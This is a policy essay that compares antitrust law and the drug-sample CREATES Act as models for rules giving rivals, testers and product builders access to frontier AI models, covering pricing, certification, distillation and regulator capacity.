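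An agreement to limit who may use new models is more likely to create a moat than an agreement to pause development, because the leading laboratories could keep developing while their competitors lost access. If the leaders really stopped development for three months while Moonshot carried on, Moonshot could nearly close its 93-day gap. A pause would protect the leaders only if it also bound their followers, or if the leaders kept improving their models in private.

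Exchanging evidence about attacks poses little danger to competition and can help every developer, so there is a good case for protecting it. The case for exempting joint restrictions is much weaker as the bill stands. It would be stronger if the Justice Department had to approve each restriction, publish as much of the reasoning as security allowed, and set an end date.

The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, but this may not help a rival seeking access. The agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that it concerns possible harm to consumers. The FTC enforces both consumer protection and competition law, so a consumer protection investigation does not mean it suspects a competition violation.

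### How European law differs

European Union law would give a rival that was refused access a better chance on some points. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, and a market share of 50 percent normally creates a presumption of dominance. That threshold is lower than the 65 percent California courts look for, but a plaintiff would still have to define a market in which one AI developer is dominant.

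The EU's traditional test for a refusal to supply is almost as strict as the American one. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery service. The Court of Justice held that a refusal would be an abuse only if the service was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller newspaper, and the service's owner had no objective justification for refusing.

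The court relaxed this test for some digital platforms in its *Android Auto* ruling of February 2025. Google had refused to make its in-car system work with the energy company Enel's electric-car charging app. The court held that a dominant company that had opened its platform to other developers could break the law by refusing one of them, even if the platform was not indispensable. The company could justify a refusal by showing that access would threaten the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it had to make access possible within a reasonable time, and could charge a fair price.

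An AI developer that sells access through an API has also opened its product to others, so a refused rival could argue that the newer test applies. If the developer were dominant, it would have to support its security reason with evidence rather than rely on a general freedom to choose its customers. It is less clear whether the ruling would help a rival that wanted to train a competing model, since Enel only wanted its app to work with Google's system.

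Article 101 covers agreements between companies. The Court of Justice has sometimes accepted restrictions that serve a legitimate public interest, such as the Dutch ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants in *Wouters* (2002). In 2023 it ruled that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, so an agreed slowdown would be risky in Europe too.

The closest European case about access to AI concerns Meta. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating a policy that kept competing AI chatbots off WhatsApp, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order temporary access. The chatbot makers already had their own models and wanted to reach WhatsApp's users, so the case is of little help in deciding whether a developer must let a competitor use its model.

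## Drafting a sample-access rule for AI on the CREATES Act model

A rival that sues an AI developer under antitrust law usually has to prove a monopoly or an agreement between companies. Since 2019, the CREATES Act has let generic drug makers sue for samples without showing that the brand company dominates a market or meant to exclude them. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have to decide what rivals may use a model for, a question that hardly arises with drug samples.

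### What the Act requires

The Act, in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lets any "eligible product developer" sue, meaning anyone seeking approval for a generic, a biosimilar (a close copy of a biologic) or another drug that relies partly on existing studies. The developer determines how much of the drug it needs for its application. The brand company must sell at a non-discriminatory price no higher than the wholesale list price, and may not add conditions. The Act would now bar Celgene from making a sale depend on the ten categories of information it demanded from Mylan.

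The developer must send its request by certified or registered mail to a named officer of the brand company, who then has 31 days to deliver the samples. If the drug has ETASU, the developer must first get authorisation from the FDA, which has 120 days to decide. For tests on people, the developer submits its test plans, consent forms and information for volunteers, and the FDA checks that they protect people about as well as the REMS does. Coleman, an FDA lawyer, explains in the presentation *Overview* that the agency may ask for missing information. The FDA rejects requests with serious gaps, and a new 120-day period begins when the developer resubmits.

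A developer with sound plans can therefore get its samples in about five months, whereas Mylan spent nearly five years trying to buy Thalomid and never got any.

The Act's authorisation process largely put the FDA's draft guidance into law, according to Covington's *CREATES Act Becomes Law* (2020). The biggest change was that a generic maker could now use the FDA's authorisation in court to force a sale of samples. The Act also amended the REMS law to make clear that supplying samples to a developer does not violate a REMS.

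A brand company can defend itself by showing that neither it nor its distributors had any of the drug to sell, that the developer could buy enough from distributors free of restrictions, or that it made a proper offer in time and the developer did not accept. It cannot defend itself by arguing that the drug is dangerous. The FDA has already examined the danger if the drug has ETASU, and Congress did not require a safety review for other drugs. The Act generally exempts drugs in short supply, but only for the first six months of the shortage.

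If the developer wins, the court must order the sale and make the brand company pay the developer's legal costs. If the company had no legitimate business justification for the delay or disobeyed the order, the court must also award the developer a sum large enough to deter such refusals. The sum cannot exceed the company's revenue from the drug between the end of the 31 days and the delivery of the samples.

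For a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, the maximum a court can take from the company grows by about $83 million a month. Delaying generics would let the company keep about $67 million a month in sales, so the court can take more than the company gains. For Celgene's two drugs, the maximum would have grown each month by six times what the company paid to settle with Mylan.

The Act also shields the brand company from liability if the developer handles the drug carelessly during testing, which removes the issue that Celgene and Mylan argued over until April 2009.

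Finally, the Act made it easier for generic makers to run their own safety systems. Before 2019, a brand company could keep selling its drug while talks over a shared system dragged on. Equitable Growth's *Congress adopts historic prescription drug pricing reform*, written by a former Senate aide who worked on the bill, calls this tactic a "safety protocol filibuster". A generic maker may now use a separate system if that system is equally safe.

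### What has happened since 2019

Some Republican lawmakers feared that the Act would bring frivolous lawsuits, according to Pink Sheet's *CREATES Act* (2019). By December 2024, only two cases had cited the Act, and neither got past the opening pleadings (Cox, *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics*, 2024).

In the first case, the generic maker Teva sued Amicus in July 2021 over samples of Galafold, a treatment for a rare inherited disease. They disagreed over how much counts as "sufficient quantities" and which company decides, according to DLA Piper's *The Pharmaceutical Corner* (2021). Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva's Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act* reports that Amicus agreed to supply what Teva had asked for, and Teva dropped the suit. In the second case, the brand company Eisai sued first, asking a court to declare that it owed the requester, Newlife,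 nothing. Eisai withdrew the suit after the companies talked. So no court has settled what the Act's main terms mean.

The small number of lawsuits could mean that brand companies now comply, or that generic makers rarely use the Act. The evidence favours compliance. Generic makers report that refusals have stopped or almost stopped, and they would have reason to complain if refusals had continued. They have also used the authorisation process, and Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* counts 60 authorisations and two denials since the Act passed. But an authorisation only shows that the FDA accepted a developer's precautions, and the developer may still have had to wait for the drug.

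The effect on prices is much less certain. Before the Act passed, the Congressional Budget Office forecast savings of $3.9 billion over ten years, according to AHA's *Health care consumer groups applaud CREATES Act reintroduced* (2019). Equitable Growth's article extended the office's federal spending forecast to all buyers and got more than $7 billion in savings, or roughly $700 million a year. Brill's estimate of the yearly loss from withheld samples was about 19 times as large, partly because he assumed nothing else was keeping generics out.

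Jennifer Kao of UCLA, interviewed in Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey* (2025), said it was unclear how well the CREATES Act was working. Her study of drugs approved up to 2013 found that those with a REMS went about 25 percent (2.9 years) longer without a generic. Kao called this an upper bound, because the drugs may differ in ways she could not measure. The figure also includes delays from other causes, such as patents on the safety programmes, which one of her co-authors had found on one in five REMS drugs. Kao suggested protecting generic makers from suits over these patents, which they can face even when they have samples.

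Cox, a lawyer who sides with the brand companies, complains that almost no information exists on how many sample requests generic makers send, how much they ask for, or how long they wait. An AI law could avoid this gap by requiring developers to publish equivalent figures every year.

### Testing, products and training

The CREATES Act provides access to samples only to support an application for approval. AI developers do not file such applications, so an AI law would have to specify the permitted purposes.

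Testing is the closest match to the CREATES Act model, and a tester needs only a limited amount of access. The case for a legal right to buy access for testing and publish the results is strong. The right would cover only models that the developer already sells, including those it sells only to approved customers. Access to unreleased models and internal documents would need a separate law on evaluators.

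A company that builds products needs a continuing supply, so the useful right is protection against being refused or cut off for competing with the supplier. According to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), Anthropic cut off Windsurf and OpenAI in 2025, then in January 2026 stopped xAI from using Claude through Cursor, an Anthropic customer. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) adds that xAI was using Cursor to help train and test its own model, so a request that looks like product use can also serve training.

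Training a rival model on a competitor's answers has no counterpart in the CREATES Act, because a generic maker does not make its drug out of the samples. A right to do so would go much further than a right to compare models, and the case for it is weaker.

| | Testing | Building products | Training a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Evaluators and AI developers with a verified identity | Companies with a product on sale or in development | Verified developers, if the supplier agrees |
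| Amount | A fixed allowance, with more on request | As much as similar customers can buy | Set by the licence |
| Safety certificate | Only for restricted models | Only for restricted models | For the finished model |
| Deadline | 14 days | 14 days, then 90 days' notice of a cut-off | None |
| Price | List price | The price similar customers pay | Negotiated |
| Maximum penalty | A small share of the model's revenue during the delay | Revenue from the supplier's competing product during the delay | Ordinary contract damages |

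### Adapting the clauses

The Act's most useful feature to copy is that it treats drugs with and without ETASU differently. According to the FDA, a generic maker needs the agency's authorisation only for a drug with ETASU. An AI law could likewise require a safety certificate only for models that the developer restricts to approved users, such as Mythos 5.2. Anyone can already buy Fable 5.2, so testers who want it would need to prove only their identity and purpose.

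CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is the obvious body to issue certificates, but Congress would have to give it new powers because its current work with developers is voluntary. It would check an applicant's security, staff and plans, as the FDA checks a generic maker's. The AI developer could submit evidence of a specific danger but could not veto the certificate.

The Act's timetable is too slow for AI. The FDA's 120 days and the brand company's 31 add up to 151 days, but in December the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind the leading closed models. An applicant might get permission to use a model after an open-weight model had caught up. A 14-day limit is demanding but realistic, since Anthropic already aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks.

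An AI law should be stricter than the CREATES Act about who qualifies and how much access they get. Cox objects that under that Act, anyone can declare itself a product developer and ask for as much of a drug as it likes. The danger is greater with AI, since Anthropic reported roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February 2026. A public register of verified applicants and a standard allowance for each purpose would both help.

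The ban on extra conditions should also be changed so that an AI developer can keep its rules against harmful uses, such as writing malicious software, but not its no-compete clause. A tester that had to accept the clause would have access to the model but no clear permission to use it for a competing developer, much as a generic drug maker can obtain samples and still face a patent on the safety programme.

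Three defences from the CREATES Act would carry over with small changes. The developer could show that it no longer sells the model, that the applicant can buy it on equal terms from a cloud company, or that it made a proper offer in time. A shortage of computing capacity could be another defence, but only if the developer also limited its own competing products. Otherwise it could cite a shortage whenever a competitor asked for access.

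Developers would also need to act quickly against misuse. If an approved user starts attacking real networks, the developer should be able to suspend the user's access at once and explain the reason to CAISI within, say, two days. CAISI could then restore access or end it.

The penalty should reflect what the developer gains from a refusal. Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year from its models and $1.2 billion from its own coding tool, and it cuts off a competing tool without good reason. With a cap based on the coding tool's revenue, a court could award up to $100 million for each month of delay. A cap based on all the developer's revenue would be $1 billion a month, far more than it could gain by excluding one small company.

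The CREATES Act's protection from liability is easy to copy for testing. An AI developer should not be liable if a certified tester ignores the developer's safety conditions and causes harm. For products, the protection should cover the customer's mistakes but not faults in the developer's model.

Under relief from shared safety systems, applicants could use their own safeguards if CAISI found them as good as the developer's. For example, Anthropic could not require a security firm to keep its results inside Claude Security.

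### What the access would cost

A price rule is easy to write, because AI companies publish their list prices. At Fable 5's launch prices, the cost of using the model is

cost = $10 × input + $50 × output

with input (tokens sent) and output (tokens received) both in millions. A test that uses 50 million of each therefore costs $500 + $2,500, or $3,000. An academic group might need a grant for this, but any company that builds AI models could pay it. At Fable 5.2's lower prices, the same test costs $2,400.

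Distillation uses far more tokens. Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories. If each exchange used 1,000 input and 2,000 output tokens, the 16 billion input tokens would cost $160,000 and the 32 billion output tokens $1.6 million, for a total of $1.76 million. If the answers were ten times as long because they included long programming tasks, the total would rise to about $16 million.

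Even $16 million is a small expense for a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, so permission to train on the answers matters much more than their price. A law that capped the price but left the no-compete clause in force would do almost nothing for a rival that wanted to train on them. If the law gave rivals permission, the supplier would reasonably want to charge for it, because it is worth far more than the price of the tokens.

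The difference in scale also makes a right to test easier to police. The distillation example uses 48 billion tokens, 480 times the 100 million in the test, so a standard testing allowance would make large-scale distillation difficult to hide. Some abuse would still be possible, because 50 million output tokens are enough for 25,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, which could noticeably improve a small specialised model. CAISI could ask testers to keep their questions and answers for inspection.

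### Non-discrimination instead of samples

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a broader rule for companies that build on AI models. Their sample law would forbid providers to discriminate unreasonably between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. This ban would also apply when the provider owns or has invested in one of the customers. Providers could not charge customers for switching to another model, or use confidential information from an app to compete with it. They would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service.

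Similar duties have applied to telephone companies and railways, and to inns in England since at least the fourteenth century. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer that Congress pass the rule, because an FTC regulation would probably face a court challenge and antitrust suits would have to address one provider at a time.

The rule suits product builders better than a sample law does because it covers slow or unreliable service as well as refusal. It also doesn't require proof of a monopoly. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending on model access in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Customers depend heavily on the three companies together, but none is close to the 65 percent share that California courts usually look for.

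The weak point of Ramzanali and Rajan's rule is the phrase "similarly situated". They say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but Anthropic would reply that a customer about to join OpenAI was not like its other customers. The phrase also leaves unclear whether a laboratory that wants to train a rival model has the same rights as a company building an accounting app.

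The sample law has drafting problems too. It has no size threshold, and its definition of a foundation model is broad enough to include ordinary statistical software. Its security clause is meant to let providers act against malicious users, but its literal meaning is only that the law does not require providers to protect against such users. A corrected version would still need someone to check a provider's security reasons, as the FDA does under the CREATES Act.

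Brookings' commentary supports a non-discrimination rule but says that refusing access to competitors probably doesn't work well at present, because a coding company that loses Claude can switch to another model. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all moving into business software, so a company that competes with them could eventually lose more than one supplier.

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make a similar case to American and European lawmakers. They note that the EU's Digital Markets Act already bans such favouritism by large platforms, but that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

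### Auditing the quality of service

A provider can harm a competitor without refusing it access. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) worry about small, lasting differences in the speed, error rates and features of inference services, where inference is the work a model does when it answers a request. They propose that auditors compare the service a provider gives its own products with the service it gives similar outside customers.

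The auditor would send the same kinds of requests from the same region and price tier, and look for gaps of more than 15 percent over seven days. For example, if the slowest 5 percent of requests took at least 4 seconds in the provider's own coding tool and at least 5 seconds in a competitor's, the gap would be 25 percent. The provider could still justify the gap with an objective reason, such as running its tool in the same building as the model. Penalties would depend on the provider's inference revenue.

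The duties would apply only to providers that compete with their customers and that those customers could not easily replace. Providers would also have to keep records of how their models choose between outside tools, so that an auditor could check, for instance, whether a shopping agent favoured the provider's partners.

These audits would usefully supplement a non-discrimination rule, because a customer cannot tell from its own account how others are treated. But the proposed speed and error tests would probably have missed the hidden filter on Fable 5, since a deliberately weakened answer can arrive on time and without an error message. An auditor would also have to compare how well the model solved the same problems for different customers.

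### Open weights and permitted distillation

Rivals with a good open-weight model would have less need for anyone's permission. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes that AI companies release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule in exchange for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

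This would help thousands of small companies without requiring each to apply separately, and competition between the cloud companies that host the models would keep prices low. The benefit would depend heavily on the schedule. An American release 120 days behind the leaders would be ahead of Amazon's Ergo but behind Moonshot's best model, so it would give customers that avoid Chinese models a better option but add little for everyone else. The most dangerous models might never pass the evaluation, so companies that need advanced hacking abilities would still depend on vetted access.

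Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, has called for a US distillation regime that would permit some training on the answers of other companies' models. As a modest step, Congress could bar AI companies from enforcing their terms against an honest, paying American customer that trains on those answers. It could go further and require them to sell to rivals for that purpose.

The modest version has more to recommend it because it would protect start-ups that now risk losing their accounts, while leaving AI companies free to hide their models' reasoning and pursue fraud. Sokhansanj also wants policy to focus on fraudulent access. But a company that can no longer enforce its terms may refuse to serve suspected distillers, so the modest version would work best with a non-discrimination rule. Congress could exclude answers about hacking and biology, and require a safety test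 before a developer released the new model's weights.

The Google search case is the nearest American precedent for making a company help rivals improve their own products. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some data on how people use its search engine. Only "qualified competitors" can get the data. They must meet security standards, accept audits, show that they plan to compete, and pose no risk to national security. A technical committee advises on the standards.

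A licence to distil could use almost the same conditions. But Mehta imposed the order nearly five years after the government sued, and only after finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google appealed in January 2026. The case shows how a court can screen rivals before they receive valuable data, but it offers little support for imposing the same duty on AI companies that no court has found to be monopolists.

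### Whether developers would still invest

An AI company that has to help its rivals has less reason to spend money on a better model. The CREATES Act largely avoids this problem because a generic maker with samples still has to wait for valid patents to expire. AI companies have no fixed period of protection, so giving rivals a right to train on a model's answers from the day it is released could destroy much of the profit from building a better one.

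Congress could delay rivals' right to train on a new model, but it would be hard to choose the length of the delay. If rivals could start after one month, the developer might lose most of its reward. If they had to wait six months, an open-weight model would probably have matched the new one already, and the right would be worth little. This is a good reason to leave training to voluntary licences while open-weight models stay so close to the leaders. If open-weight models fell a year or two behind, a compulsory licence after six months would be worth considering.

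Sokhansanj answers the complaint about free-riding by arguing that AI companies also built on other people's work. This weakens the companies' moral claim to exclude others, but it does not show that they would keep investing if rivals could copy each model immediately.

Testing poses almost no threat to investment, because a tester does not need to keep the model's answers for training. A developer may lose sales when a test shows its model is worse than advertised, but the law has no reason to protect those sales. Product rules fall in between, because they could reduce what Anthropic earns from Claude Code, but Anthropic would still collect its usual price for every token a competing tool used.

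### Misuse, overload and capture

Opponents of sample access for drugs also warned about misuse. *Don't sell out safety*, a 2016 article, attacked an earlier bill that would have approved a sale automatically if the FDA did not act within 60 days. It argued that dangerous drugs could reach the wrong hands. In the CREATES Act, Congress doubled the period and left out automatic approval. An AI law should also omit automatic approval, at least for restricted models. An applicant that has waited too long could instead ask a court to order a decision.

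Developers can monitor approved users and cut them off, but one working exploit can still spread widely and harm far more people than a drug sample of a few thousand pills could. Approved users should therefore start with a small usage allowance and get more after a period without problems.

The regulator's capacity may be the most serious practical difficulty. The FDA did not publish draft guidance on authorisations until September 2022, almost three years after the Act passed, and left many questions open, according to *Behind schedule, FDA releases guidance describing process for obtaining access* (Gaffney, 2022). AI companies would release several generations of models in that time.

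The FDA's 62 decisions are also far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of organisations that Anthropic thinks will need advanced security tools. If 10,000 organisations applied each year and each review took 20 hours, CAISI would need about 110 full-time reviewers. It could reduce the work by certifying each organisation once for all models of similar ability, so that a firm approved for an Anthropic model would not need another review for a comparable OpenAI model.

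Incumbents could also capture CAISI, the certifier. It would depend on AI companies for technical advice, and its staff might hope to work for them later. CAISI could then set security standards that only large applicants could afford. It could also be too lenient toward start-ups if politicians judged it by how many it approved. The FDA asks applicants to fix smaller problems before it decides, so its 97 percent approval rate does not prove that it was lax.

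If CAISI published its decisions, either bias would be easier to detect. It could report how often it approved large and small applicants, how long each group waited, and how many approved users later misused a model. Fees paid into a common fund would keep CAISI from depending on any one AI company. Applicants and developers should be able to appeal to a panel with no commercial ties to either.
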